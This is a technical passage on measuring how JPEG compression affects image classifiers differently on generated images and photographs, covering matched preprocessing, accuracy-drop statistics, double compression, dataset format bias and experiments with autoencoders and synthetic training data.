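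Object classifiers usually shrink an image before they process it, often to 224 by 224 pixels, and shrinking averages away some of the compression damage. If a tester compresses generated images at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and photographs at 400 by 300, the same quality setting will probably leave more visible damage in the photographs by the time they reach the classifier. The fair procedure is to crop and resize both sets to one size before compressing them and passing them to the classifier. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies* does part of this preparation by resizing 10,000 ImageNet photographs to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and saving them as JPEGs at quality 95 before analysing them with the same tools as the generated images. Enlarging small photographs leaves its own marks, though, so it is better to choose a size that requires shrinking both sets.

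The files should also have the same compression history, usually achieved by starting from uncompressed photographs or giving the generated images an equivalent first compression. After that, both sets need the same encoder, quality setting and treatment of colour. A quality of 50 in one program isn't necessarily the same as 50 in another.

The tester should also apply the damage at several severities. Liu and colleagues describe two studies of adversarial perturbations, one of which found transformers more robust than convolutional networks while the other found no advantage. They attribute the conflict to the different strengths of perturbation. A comparison that used only light or only heavy compression could go wrong in the same way.

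Finally, the comparison should include several classifiers, not just CLIP. CLIP shares a text encoder with Stable Diffusion, which gives it an advantage on undamaged Stable Diffusion images, and nobody knows whether that advantage remains after compression.

### How clean accuracy distorts the drop

Even if all of this is equal, the classifier's clean accuracy will probably differ between the two sets, and it can lose more accuracy on the set where it starts higher.

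Equal drops in accuracy can also be misleading when the networks start from different accuracies. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with one trained on generated images. Adding artificial snow to the test images lowers the first network's accuracy from 80.1% to 44.3% and the second's from 42.9% to 7.1%. Both lose 35.8 points, but the first keeps 55% of its original accuracy and the second keeps 17%.

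In an invented example, a tester applies the same compression to 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated images and records the classifier's result on each image before and after. After compression, the classifier misclassifies some images it had recognised ("lost") and recognises a few it had misclassified ("gained").

| Invented example | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 760 | 940 |
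| Lost | 80 | 110 |
| Gained | 20 | 15 |
| Correct after | 700 | 845 |
| Accuracy drop (points) | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Relative drop (%) | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| Lost, as share of those correct before (%) | 10.5 | 11.7 |

Compression lowers the classifier's accuracy by more than one and a half times as many points on the generated images as on the photographs. But before compression, the classifier got 940 generated images right and only 760 photographs. After compression, it misclassified 110 of those generated images (11.7%) and 80 of those photographs (10.5%). The gap between the accuracy drops therefore overstates the difference in fragility.

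The accuracy drop depends on three quantities:

drop = a · l − (1 − a) · g

Here a is clean accuracy, l is the share of initially correct images that the classifier gets wrong after the damage, and g is the share of initially wrong images that it then gets right. For the photographs, l is 10.5% and g is 20 out of 240, or 8.3%. If the generated images had the same l and g but kept their clean accuracy of 94%, their accuracy would drop by 0.94 × 10.5% − 0.06 × 8.3%, or about 9.4 points. The observed drop is 9.5 points, so the difference in clean accuracy can explain nearly all of the gap.

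The relative drop doesn't fully solve the problem, because it combines losses (images the classifier gets wrong only after the damage) with gains (images it gets right only after the damage), and a set with few initial mistakes has few images to gain. The loss among initially correct images is a cleaner measure of fragility, but it still depends on the classifier's initial confidence, since an image it barely got right is easier to lose. If generated images are simpler on average, the classifier may start out more confident about them, which would hide some of its fragility. A careful tester would also compare generated images and photographs on which the classifier's initial confidence was similar.

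### How much of the difference could be chance

The standard error of the accuracy drop indicates how much it would typically vary if the tester repeated the experiment with new images. Because the tester classifies each image twice, the calculation should use the change in each image's result. Let the change be 1 for a lost image, −1 for a gained image and 0 for the rest. With L lost and G gained out of n images, the average change is (L − G)/n, which is the accuracy drop. The average of the squared changes is (L + G)/n, since both 1 and −1 have a square of 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

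SE = √{[(L + G)/n − ((L − G)/n)²] / n}

For the photographs in the invented example, this is √[(0.100 − 0.060²)/1,000], or about 1.0 point. For the generated images, it is √[(0.125 − 0.095²)/1,000], or about 1.1 points. Treating the results before and after damage as if they came from different images would overstate the uncertainty, giving about 2.0 and 1.4 points.

The photographs and generated images are separate samples, so the variances of their accuracy drops add. The standard error of the difference between the two drops is √(0.98² + 1.08²), or about 1.5 points. The difference is 3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 6.4. By the usual standard, the tester could report that accuracy dropped significantly more on the generated images.

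The loss among initially correct images does not differ clearly between photographs and generated images, even though the same 2,000 images show a significant difference in accuracy drop. The standard error of the loss l is √[l(1 − l)/m], where m is the number of images that were correct at first. This is about 1.1 points for the photographs and 1.0 for the generated images, which again gives about 1.5 for the difference. The difference itself is only 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.8 to 4.2. If the true difference were 1.2 points, the tester would need roughly 13,000 images of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it.

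These calculations assume that the images are independent. But a classifier tends to get images of one class right or wrong together, especially when they come from the same prompt, so the real uncertainty is likely to be larger. A tester can allow for this by picking whole classes at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference using the same picks for both sets. After many rounds of this, each with new picks, the standard deviation of the results is a more realistic standard error.

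## Why JPEG compression can change a generated image more than a photograph

Even with enough images, a comparison can mislead if the photographs were already JPEGs and the generated images were not. JPEG saves space mainly by rounding numbers, and rounding a number again often leaves it unchanged. A photograph from the web has usually gone through this rounding at least once before the test, unlike a generated image taken straight from the decoder. The test may therefore change the generated image more, even if JPEG would have affected both images equally had neither been compressed before. How much more depends on the settings of the two compressions and on what happens to the photograph between them.

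### How JPEG works

The JPEG standard from the ITU (1992), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines the core of the method. A typical encoder goes through these steps:

1. It converts the colours. Each pixel starts with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The encoder replaces them with a brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour values that record how far blue and red differ from the brightness.
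2. It usually halves the resolution of the two colour channels in both directions, because people see fine colour detail less well than fine brightness detail. Four neighbouring pixels then share one pair of colour values. This is chroma subsampling.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value, so that the middle of the range becomes zero.
4. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. The transform describes the block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from a completely flat one to a fine checkerboard, and gives the amount of each pattern as a number, or coefficient.
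5. It divides each coefficient by a number from a quantisation table (the step) and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
6. It stores the whole numbers in a compact code without further loss.

The decoder multiplies each stored number by its step size, turns the coefficients back into pixels and rounds the pixels to whole numbers. It can't undo the encoder's rounding in step 5, which causes most of the damage.

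The coefficient for the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

S(u,v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ s(x,y) · cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

where s(x,y) is the value at position (x,y) in the block, x and y run from 0 to 7, C(0) is 1/√2 and C is 1 for every other frequency. For the flat pattern, with u and v both zero, this equals eight times the block's average. If every value in a block is 5, for example, the first coefficient is 40 and the other 63 are zero.

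The ITU's JPEG standard (CCITT, 1992) prescribes no default quantisation tables, but an annex gives two examples. The first row of the brightness table begins with steps of 16, 11, 10 and 16, and the step for the finest pattern is 99, so fine patterns are rounded much more coarsely than broad ones. According to the annex, halving all the steps usually gives an image almost indistinguishable from the original.

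The "quality" setting is a convention of particular programs, and the same number may correspond to different tables in different programs. The widely used libjpeg library multiplies the example tables by (200 − 2Q)% for a quality Q of 50 or more, and by (5000/Q)% below that. Quality 50 therefore leaves the example tables unchanged, quality 75 halves the steps, and quality 96 reduces the brightness steps to between 1 and 10.

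### Rounding the same number twice

Suppose one coefficient in an uncompressed generated image is 37, and the test uses a quantization step of 10. The encoder divides 37 by 10 and rounds 3.7 to 4. The decoder multiplies 4 by 10 and gets 40, so the coefficient has changed by 3.

If a photograph has already been compressed with the same step, its coefficient must be a multiple of 10, say 40. The encoder divides 40 by 10 and gets exactly 4, and the decoder returns 40, so the test doesn't change the coefficient. It may also have been 37 when the camera recorded it, but the change to 40 happened before the test, so it is part of what the tester calls the clean image.

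With a coarser step, the photograph can change more than the generated image. At a step of 16, the encoder divides the generated image's coefficient of 37 by 16 and rounds 2.3 to 2, and the decoder returns 32, a change of 5. The photograph's coefficient of 40 divided by 16 is 2.5, so the decoder returns either 32 or 48, depending on how the encoder treats ties and on tiny errors left by the earlier rounding of pixels. Both results change the coefficient by 8. For the third coefficient in the first row, libjpeg uses a step of 10 at quality 50 and a step of 16 at quality 31.

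A single pair of numbers can be unrepresentative, so the table also gives average changes. The averages assume that every value is equally likely in the uncompressed image and that every multiple of 10 is equally likely in the photograph.

| Step in the test | Change to 37 (uncompressed) | Change to 40 (earlier step of 10) | Average change, uncompressed | Average change, earlier step of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
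| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 16 | 5 | 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7 | 10 | 7.5 | 6.7 |

The photograph has a clear advantage when the test repeats the earlier step or uses one that divides it evenly. At test steps of 16 and 20, it has no advantage on average, and it can be at a disadvantage when the changes are squared, which gives large ones more weight. If p is the earlier step, q is the test's step and g is their greatest common divisor, the average squared change is q²/12 for the uncompressed image. For the photograph, it is (q² − g²)/12 if q/g is odd and (q² + 2g²)/12 if q/g is even. With p = 10 and q = 20, that gives 50 for the photograph and about 33 for the uncompressed image.

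Real coefficients aren't spread so evenly. Those for fine patterns are mostly close to zero, and for these the photograph keeps an advantage whatever step the test uses. If a fine pattern in the photograph originally had a coefficient of 4, the earlier compression at step 10 rounded it to zero, and compressing it again leaves it at zero. In an uncompressed image the coefficient is still 4, so the test can change it. This advantage is limited to the faint detail that the earlier compression removed.

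ImageNet photographs may have lost little of that detail to earlier compression. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of them have a JPEG quality of 96. At that quality, libjpeg uses a step of only 1 for the coefficient in the example, so the photograph can hold a 37 just as the generated image can, and a test at step 10 changes both by 3. For the finest brightness pattern, the step at quality 96 is 8, so the earlier compression removed only amounts below 4. A test at quality 50 uses a step of 99 and removes everything below about 50. This suggests that the compression history of a typical ImageNet photograph makes little difference to a test at moderate or strong compression. It should matter more in a very light test, or for photographs once saved at low quality.

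A JPEG file's quality setting describes only its most recent save. Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (*TrueFake*, 2025) uploaded images to three social networks and downloaded them again. They estimated that Facebook recompressed at qualities from 61 to 92, X at 87 and Telegram at 85, and all three also shrank large images. A photograph that passed through one of these sites and was later saved at 96 has lost more than that setting indicates. Even a PNG file, which stores pixels without loss, may hold an image that was previously compressed as a JPEG. The face collection FFHQ, for example, consists of PNG files, but its photographs come from Flickr, where many were presumably JPEGs.

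### When the block grids do not line up

The example with 37 and 40 works only if both compressions divide the image into the same blocks. *Aligned and Non-Aligned Double JPEG Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) calls this aligned double compression. If somebody crops the photograph between the two compressions, the second grid of blocks usually starts in a different place, and the double compression is non-aligned.

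If three pixels are cropped from the left edge, for instance, each new block contains parts of two old ones. Its coefficients mix the contents of both and are no longer multiples of the old quantization steps. A crop at a random position has a 1 in 64 chance of keeping the brightness blocks aligned. With the usual chroma subsampling, the colour blocks cover 16 by 16 pixels, so the chance of keeping both grids aligned is 1 in 256. But a central crop from 256 by 256 to 224 by 224 pixels starts 16 pixels in from each edge and preserves both grids.

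Resizing disrupts the old grid more thoroughly. If a tester shrinks a photograph from 500 to 224 pixels across, each new block is about 18 old pixels wide, or more than two old blocks, and each new pixel blends several old ones. The coefficients can then take almost any value, as in an uncompressed image. The photograph still lacks the faint detail that its first compression removed, but shrinking also removes the finest detail from the generated image, so the two become more alike.

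The result of a JPEG test can therefore depend on whether the tester compresses images before or after resizing them to the 224 pixels that many classifiers expect. Saving a JPEG photograph at a lower quality before shrinking it produces aligned double compression, so the photograph's earlier compression has its full effect. Shrinking the photograph first should remove most of that effect.

The order of compression and resizing also matters because shrinking an image averages away some of the compression damage, and more of it in larger images. After shrinking to 224 pixels, an 8-pixel JPEG block from a 1,024-pixel image is 1.75 pixels wide, while one from a 500-pixel photograph is about 3.6 pixels wide. Compressing before resizing tends to favour large generated images, while the history effect tends to favour photographs. The two biases could partly cancel, so a tester who found equal accuracy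 drops might wrongly conclude that neither existed.

### File format in datasets of real and generated images

Research on detectors of generated images provides the clearest measurements of how saving photographs and generated images differently can affect results. Grommelt and colleagues examined six datasets used to train or test these detectors. In all six, the generated images were PNG files and all or most of the photographs had been JPEG-compressed. One dataset had saved its photographs as PNGs after compression, so the file names no longer showed the difference, though the effects of compression remained in the pixels.

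Grommelt and colleagues used *GenImage*, which combines all of ImageNet's photographs with PNG images from eight generators. A ResNet-50 detector trained on photographs and images from one of these generators reaches 98.8 to 99.9% accuracy on new images of the same kinds. When Grommelt and colleagues retrained these detectors and compressed the test images, accuracy fell sharply even at JPEG quality 95. The detectors were still rarely wrong when they labelled an image as generated, but they now labelled many generated images as photographs.

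This may be because the detectors learned to treat traces of JPEG compression as the mark of a photograph, or because compression destroyed the generator's traces. To distinguish between these explanations, Grommelt and colleagues compressed photographs from FFHQ, which contain no generator traces, and ran them through the detector trained on Midjourney images.

| FFHQ photographs | Labelled as natural (%) |
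|---|---|
| Original PNG files | 80.5 |
| JPEG quality 95 | 94.8 |
| JPEG quality 90 | 98.9 |
| JPEG quality 80 | 99.95 |
| JPEG quality 60 | 100.0 |

The detector recognised photographs more accurately as compression lowered their quality. Compression alone evidently made it more likely to classify an image as a photograph, so it had learned to use signs of compression along with whatever it had learned about Midjourney images. FFHQ's photographs had probably been compressed already, but the result still holds because the detector responded to the added compression.

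Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors only on photographs of quality 96 and generated images that they had compressed at the same quality. They tested each detector on images from all eight generators and averaged the results. On images compressed at quality 95, the original detectors scored 53.9%, little better than guessing, and the new ones scored 67.2%, about the same as the 66.9% that *GenImage* reports for ordinary ResNet-50 detectors on uncompressed test sets. At quality 60, the original detectors scored 50.6% and the new ones 55.1%. So the difference in compression between photographs and generated images in the original training data explains much of the detectors' apparent fragility under light compression. It explains less under strong compression, which may actually remove generator traces, although the new detectors were also not trained on images of such low quality.

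Image size caused a similar problem. Most ImageNet photographs measure roughly 450 to 550 pixels per side, while *GenImage*'s generators produce squares of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels. Resizing them all to 224 pixels leaves different artifacts depending on the original size. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs that were close in size to the generated images they were trained on. When Grommelt and colleagues matched both size and JPEG quality for the three 512-pixel generators, the detectors' average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the matched training sets had fewer than a quarter as many images.

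Not every detector depends on file history to this extent. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (*On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models*, 2022) tested four detectors on JPEG photographs and on uncompressed images from twelve generators. They then repeated the test after randomly cropping both kinds of image, resizing them to 200 by 200 pixels and compressing them at JPEG qualities from 65 to 100. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher "generated" score than a randomly chosen photograph. The best detector, whose training had included heavily altered images, had an average AUC of 92.8% in the first test and 90.8% in the second. The average for a detector that relies on the frequency spectrum fell from 75.2% to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The second test changed size and compression together,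 so these figures can't show how much of either drop came from removing the difference in file format.

The same study suggests that resizing is especially harmful to generator traces because it can erase fine, high-frequency detail. Resizing every image before a test reduces the influence of compression history, but it can also remove a real difference between generated images and photographs. This loss matters less for an object classifier that resizes its input anyway, since the classifier would never have received that detail.

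Grommelt and colleagues cite evidence that diffusion models trained on JPEGs reproduce marks resembling those of JPEG compression. A new generated image may therefore look slightly compressed to a classifier even though it has never been compressed. Its coefficients would not necessarily fall on exact multiples of a quantization step, however, so JPEG compression could still change it as it would any uncompressed image.

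### Object classifiers and faint traces

In *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* (2020), Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues tested whether compression matters as much for recognising objects as for finding faint traces. They trained four network designs to identify which of 28 camera models took a photograph and to distinguish images made by CycleGAN, an older generator, from originals. They also trained the same designs to recognise objects in 16 ImageNet classes and to sort images from the LSUN collection into 20 categories.

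One experiment used images all saved at quality 100, with patches cut either along the JPEG block grid or at random positions. Networks trained to identify cameras from aligned patches were at most 71% accurate on randomly placed ones. In every other combination of training and test patches, accuracy was above 88%. For the ImageNet and LSUN tasks, alignment made no consistent difference.

Another experiment used test images with JPEG qualities from 50 to 99. Accuracy at identifying the camera could fall below 20% when the networks had trained without added compression, but rose above 85% when half the training images had a quality of 50. Accuracy at recognizing objects and scenes varied much less.

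These results suggest that an object classifier may not be strongly affected by a file's history even if a detector is. An object classifier that barely responds to a shifted grid or a change of quality from 99 to 50 is unlikely to respond strongly to whether a photograph was first saved at quality 96. But the networks chose among only 16 or 20 classes, and distinguishing 1,000 ImageNet classes may depend more on fine texture. Mandelli and colleagues also didn't test qualities below 50 or object recognition on generated images.

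### Controlling for compression history

One way to remove the difference is to process the generated images as the photographs were processed. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) does this for a detector test with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images from *GenImage*, compressing the generated ones at qualities close to those of the photographs. For an object classifier, a tester could pair each generated image with a photograph of the same class, resize the generated image to the photograph's dimensions, and save it with the photograph's quantisation tables and chroma subsampling.

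The tester should measure clean accuracy after this first compression. Otherwise the accuracy drop on generated images would include the damage from two compressions, while the drop on photographs would include the damage from only one. Both sets also need the same crops and resizing afterwards, so that the block grids of the first and second compressions line up equally often in each set.

Adding random JPEG compression to both sets makes them more similar but leaves part of the original difference. Grommelt and colleagues point out that this compresses the photographs twice and the generated images only once. Compressing the generated images to match the photographs' last save doesn't reproduce any earlier saves either, and a tester often has no record of those.

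Starting from uncompressed photographs avoids this uncertainty. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm* also uses Synthbuster, a dataset that keeps both real and generated images uncompressed. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports detector results separately for compressed and uncompressed collections of photographs. Its own detector does not show the format bias, but some competing detectors behave less consistently. For object recognition, it is difficult to find enough uncompressed photographs of the right classes. Taking new ones may introduce other differences, such as tidier backgrounds or better cameras.

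If uncompressed photographs are available, the most informative experiment would use two copies of every photograph and generated image, one uncompressed and one already compressed at quality 96 (an invented figure). The tester would then apply the same test compression to all the copies.

| Accuracy drop in the test (points) | No earlier compression | Earlier compression at quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
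| Photographs | 9 | 7 |
| Generated images | 10 | 8 |

The usual comparison is between photographs that are already JPEGs and generated images that are not, so it would show a drop of 7 points for the photographs and 10 for the generated images. Compression history accounts for two points of that three-point gap, because an earlier compression reduces the drop by two points in both rows. The remaining point comes from some other difference between photographs and generated images.

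If the two columns had been equal, compression history would not matter, and any gap between photographs and generated images would need another explanation, such as different content, fine detail supplied by the decoder or a difference in clean accuracy. Equal rows would have meant that history explained the whole gap and that both kinds of image were equally sensitive to compression. The earlier compression might also help one kind more than the other, for example photographs by two points and generated images by four. The effect of history would then depend on the image source, so the tester could not correct a published result by subtracting a fixed amount.

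A tester without uncompressed photographs can still fill in the lower row of the table. A difference within that row would show that compression history can affect an object classifier's accuracy drop, but not how large the effect is on photographs. The tester could also run the test twice, compressing the images before resizing in one run and after resizing in the other. If a gap between JPEG photographs and uncompressed generated images is smaller when resizing comes first, compression history is a plausible cause, but so is the change in block size. The tester could rule out block size by bringing all the images to the same dimensions before the first compression.

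Without a published matched comparison, we can only infer the effect of compression history on an object classifier from arithmetic and from related tasks. For ImageNet photographs at quality 96 and a test at quality 50 or below, both suggest that the two columns would be close. A large difference would probably mean that the classifier depends on much fainter detail than Mandelli and colleagues' results suggest.

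## What reconstruction and training experiments show about fine detail

Compression might reduce a classifier's accuracy more on generated images than on photographs, even if both had the same compression history. Suppose a classifier recognises a generated bench mainly by its wood grain and a photographed bench mainly by its outline. JPEG compression removes fine detail first, so the classifier would be more likely to misclassify the generated bench. A literature search found no direct test of this fragile-detail hypothesis, but three sets of experiments seem at first to support it.

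### Low and high spatial frequencies

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. A clear sky changes slowly, so it has mostly low frequencies, while fur, grass and small print change every few pixels and have many high ones. A Fourier transform describes any image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a filter deletes some of them. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies, which leaves a blurred picture, and a high-pass filter keeps the high ones, which leaves edges and texture on a nearly uniform background.

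The highest frequency a pixel grid can hold is the Nyquist frequency, at which light and dark pixels alternate. In an image 256 pixels wide, this is 128 cycles across the image. A JPEG pattern with horizontal frequency u, from 0 to 7, lies at u/8 of the Nyquist frequency. JPEG usually rounds the high-frequency patterns most coarsely, so strong compression acts partly as a low-pass filter.

In photographs, amplitude falls roughly as a power of spatial frequency, S(f) ∝ f^−α. If α is 1, doubling the frequency halves the amplitude. *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) reports that most of the information in ordinary colour images lies in a narrow band of low frequencies. Fine detail lies in the high frequencies and is fainter, but a classifier can still use it. In one of the experiments below, a network that received only high frequencies classified about half of the test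 photographs correctly.

### What an autoencoder does to a photograph

Researchers can study a generator's autoencoder separately by encoding a photograph and then decoding it, with no prompt or denoising. Any difference between the reconstruction and the photograph comes from the autoencoder.

*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) measured this difference for the autoencoder of PixArt, a text-to-image model. Reconstruction removed about 0.2 dex of high-frequency power, a loss of roughly 37%. Changes to the latent also had 3.5 to 11 times less effect on high frequencies than matched changes made directly to pixels. A generator that works on latents therefore seems to have limited control over fine detail.

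*TokBench* (2025) ran existing text-reading and face-recognition programs on reconstructed images and found that current autoencoders still preserve fine features poorly, especially when the text or face is small. *ChannelTok* (2026) reconstructed the ImageNet validation photographs with an autoencoder that can store an image in a varying number of units. A classifier built on DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, was steadily more accurate on the reconstructions as the number of units rose.

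In *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) passed chest X-rays through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the reconstructions with the originals. Their structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, averaged 0.93 for X-rays from one hospital and 0.85 for those from another. A radiologist gave 100 reconstructions an average score of 4.51 out of 5. However, the small labels printed in the corner of the X-rays were scrambled in almost every case.

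These results suggest that a fixed classifier would lose some accuracy on reconstructions, mostly where the answer depends on a small detail. None of the four papers tested whether compression reduces accuracy more on reconstructions than on the originals.

### Training on images from successive generators

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) studied fine detail by training classifiers on generated images. They used each of thirteen generators, released between 2022 and 2025, to make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's 100,000 images alone and tested it on ImageNet's validation photographs of the same classes, 50 per class. As a baseline, they trained the same network on 100,000 photographs. The table shows results for six of the generators, with the class name as the prompt.

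| Source of training images | Released | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on new images from the same generator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 38.9 | 94.6 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

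Newer generators tend to produce worse training data, although the decline is uneven. The networks learn their training images well (last column), but what they learn doesn't transfer to photographs.

Much of the decline seems to come from a lack of variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured density, which is high when many generated images lie close to real ones in feature space, and coverage, the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby. Many of the generators that made poor training data had high density and low coverage. Coverage and accuracy on photographs both rose when the prompts were detailed captions of real photographs.

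Fine detail seems to be a separate problem from layout, in that a better prompt can improve a scene's layout without correcting its texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested structure without texture by converting all the images to depth maps, which record only how far away each part of the scene is. They tested texture without overall structure by training a network that examines patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Training on generated images was a much smaller disadvantage with depth maps than with patches. Detailed captions improved the results for depth maps but barely changed those for patches, and the same contrast appeared between low and high frequencies.

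### The autoencoder test

Several stages in a generator could distort texture, so to isolate the autoencoder's effect, Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed their training photographs through the autoencoders of three generators and trained a new ResNet-50 on each set of reconstructions. They tested these networks on photographs that had not been through an autoencoder. For the two filtered conditions, they presumably filtered the test photographs the same way as the training images, as in their main experiment.

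| Autoencoder applied to the training photographs | All frequencies (%) | Low-pass (%) | High-pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 64.5 | 51.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
| SDXL | 69.7 | 62.8 | 37.1 |
| Flux | 70.6 | 63.4 | 37.7 |

With the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder, accuracy fell by 14.0 points in the high-pass condition, but by only 1.4 points in the low-pass condition and 2.5 with all frequencies present. The test set has 10,000 photographs, so the choice of photographs is very unlikely to explain the 14-point drop. The 1.4-point drop is small enough that a second training run might change it noticeably.

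The paper's filter definitions appear to be reversed. Under them, high-pass images retain frequencies up to 0.2 of the Nyquist frequency and low-pass images retain those from 0.8 upwards. Elsewhere the paper uses the names normally, for example when it explains that low-pass filtering removes the part of the spectrum where generated images may be unrealistic. The high-pass column is therefore almost certainly the one that measures fine detail.

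The exact cut-offs are less clear. If the mistake is only that the inequality signs are reversed, the high-pass images keep frequencies above 0.2 and the low-pass images keep those below 0.8, so both include everything between 0.2 and 0.8. If the two ranges are swapped, the high-pass images keep only frequencies above 0.8 and the low-pass images only those below 0.2. Among JPEG's purely horizontal patterns, the high-pass images would include u = 2 to u = 7 under the first reading, but only u = 7 under the second. The autoencoder clearly affects detail somewhere in this range, but it may not be the same detail that a particular JPEG setting removes.

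It is also unclear whether the autoencoder erases useful detail, so the network has less to learn from, or replaces it with other detail, so the network learns cues that photographs lack. Both training and testing a network on high-pass reconstructions could separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered to about 51.6%, that would suggest replacement, because the decoder's detail would still identify the classes. If accuracy stayed low, erasure would be more likely.

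The autoencoder accounts for little of the accuracy lost by training on generated images. A network trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images is 27.5 points less accurate on photographs than one trained on photographs, and the autoencoder alone lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. For Flux-dev, the gap is 53.7 points, of which the autoencoder accounts for 2.4. The three autoencoders also give almost the same results, so differences between them can't explain why newer generators do worse.

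### Networks trained on generated images under JPEG compression

In an earlier study, *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), Singh and colleagues compared networks trained on real images with networks trained on generated ones, testing all of them on JPEG-compressed photographs. The generated images came from older generators. The table includes the two ResNet-50s whose accuracy under artificial snow appeared in an earlier section.

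| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under JPEG (%) | Share of clean accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Real | 80.12 | 47.03 | 59 |
| ResNet-50 | Generated | 42.89 | 7.09 | 17 |
| ViT-B | Real | 76.78 | 49.82 | 65 |
| ViT-B | Generated | 50.96 | 20.91 | 41 |
| CLIP | Real | 68.27 | 41.81 | 61 |
| SynCLIP | Generated | 55.11 | 16.34 | 30 |
| MAE | Real | 67.59 | 30.38 | 45 |
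| SynCLR | Generated | 80.46 | 39.66 | 49 |

The two ResNet-50s lose similar amounts of accuracy, 33.1 and 35.8 points, but the one trained on generated images has almost none left. Singh and colleagues suggest that real datasets already contain common kinds of image damage, so a network trained on them learns to classify damaged images. Generated images lack this damage, so a network trained only on them isn't exposed to it until the test.

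This explanation is plausible, but it probably isn't specific to JPEG. The ResNet-50 trained on generated images kept 12% of its clean accuracy under shot noise, 13% under motion blur and 17% under pixelation. It lost most of its accuracy under both noise and blur, even though noise adds fine detail and blur removes it. It kept 64% under a simulated lack of focus in nearby objects. The explanation is also weaker for strong compression than for light compression, because most ImageNet photographs have a JPEG quality of 96 and so contain little visible compression damage to learn from.

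The simplest of several other possible causes is that the ResNet-50 trained on generated images was already a poor classifier of undamaged photographs. It may have recognised many of them with little confidence, so that slight damage was enough to change its answer. SynCLR has about the same clean accuracy as the ResNet-50 trained on photographs, but its accuracy under JPEG compression is 7.4 points lower, so low clean accuracy can't be the whole explanation. However, SynCLR has a different design, and Singh and colleagues trained its final layer on ImageNet photographs, so it wasn't trained only on generated images.

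The networks also differ in training method. Singh and colleagues took the real-image baselines for the ordinary classifiers from a software library. The library's ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 80.12%, compared with 76.1% for the one Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, so it probably had a more modern training procedure. Such procedures often distort the training images heavily, which can improve robustness by itself. Training method clearly matters for MAE, which learned from real images by filling in hidden parts and kept a smaller share of its accuracy under JPEG compression than SynCLR did.

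Robustness also depends on the prompts and the number of training images. Singh and colleagues tested versions of the ViT-B trained on different sets of Stable Diffusion images. The version trained on a million images prompted by class names kept 39% of its clean accuracy on average over the ImageNet-C corruptions. The version trained on 16 million images from 80 varied prompt templates kept 54%. Neither set had added camera noise or compression, so the larger, more varied set improved robustness without them. However, some of the templates may have described poor-quality pictures, which would partly support the original explanation.

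Adding real images to the training set also helps. CLIP networks trained on 371 million images kept 52% of their clean accuracy when the images were all real or a mixture of real and generated, but 31% when they were all generated. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (Bansal and Grover, 2023) similarly reports that classifiers trained on photographs plus an equal number of generated images do well on ImageNet-C, while classifiers trained only on generated images reach about 30% on undamaged ImageNet photographs. The real images may help because they contain damage, or because they make the network better at recognising photographs in general.

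A researcher could distinguish between these causes by training three ResNet-50s identically: one on photographs, one on generated images, and one on generated images with realistic noise, blur and compression added. If the main cause is that generated images lack these flaws, the third network should keep nearly as much of its accuracy under JPEG compression as the first.

### Objects without their defining features

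The third set of experiments did use generated images as the test. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2024) prompted diffusion models for common objects with changes to the features people recognise them by, such as shape, colour or surface pattern. Object detectors and image classifiers often still identified the original object, in some cases even when the prompt removed all of these features. The effect varied widely between objects and generators.

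Sato and colleagues suspected that the classifiers were using "non-robust" features, patterns that help a network identify a class but mean little to people. They trained a second set of classifiers on images modified to contain mainly robust features. For some objects, removing the defining features lowered the accuracy of these classifiers more than that of ordinary ones, as expected if the ordinary classifiers had been using other features. The check failed for one class because the modified training images no longer resembled the object, and the new classifier was inaccurate even on normal pictures of it.

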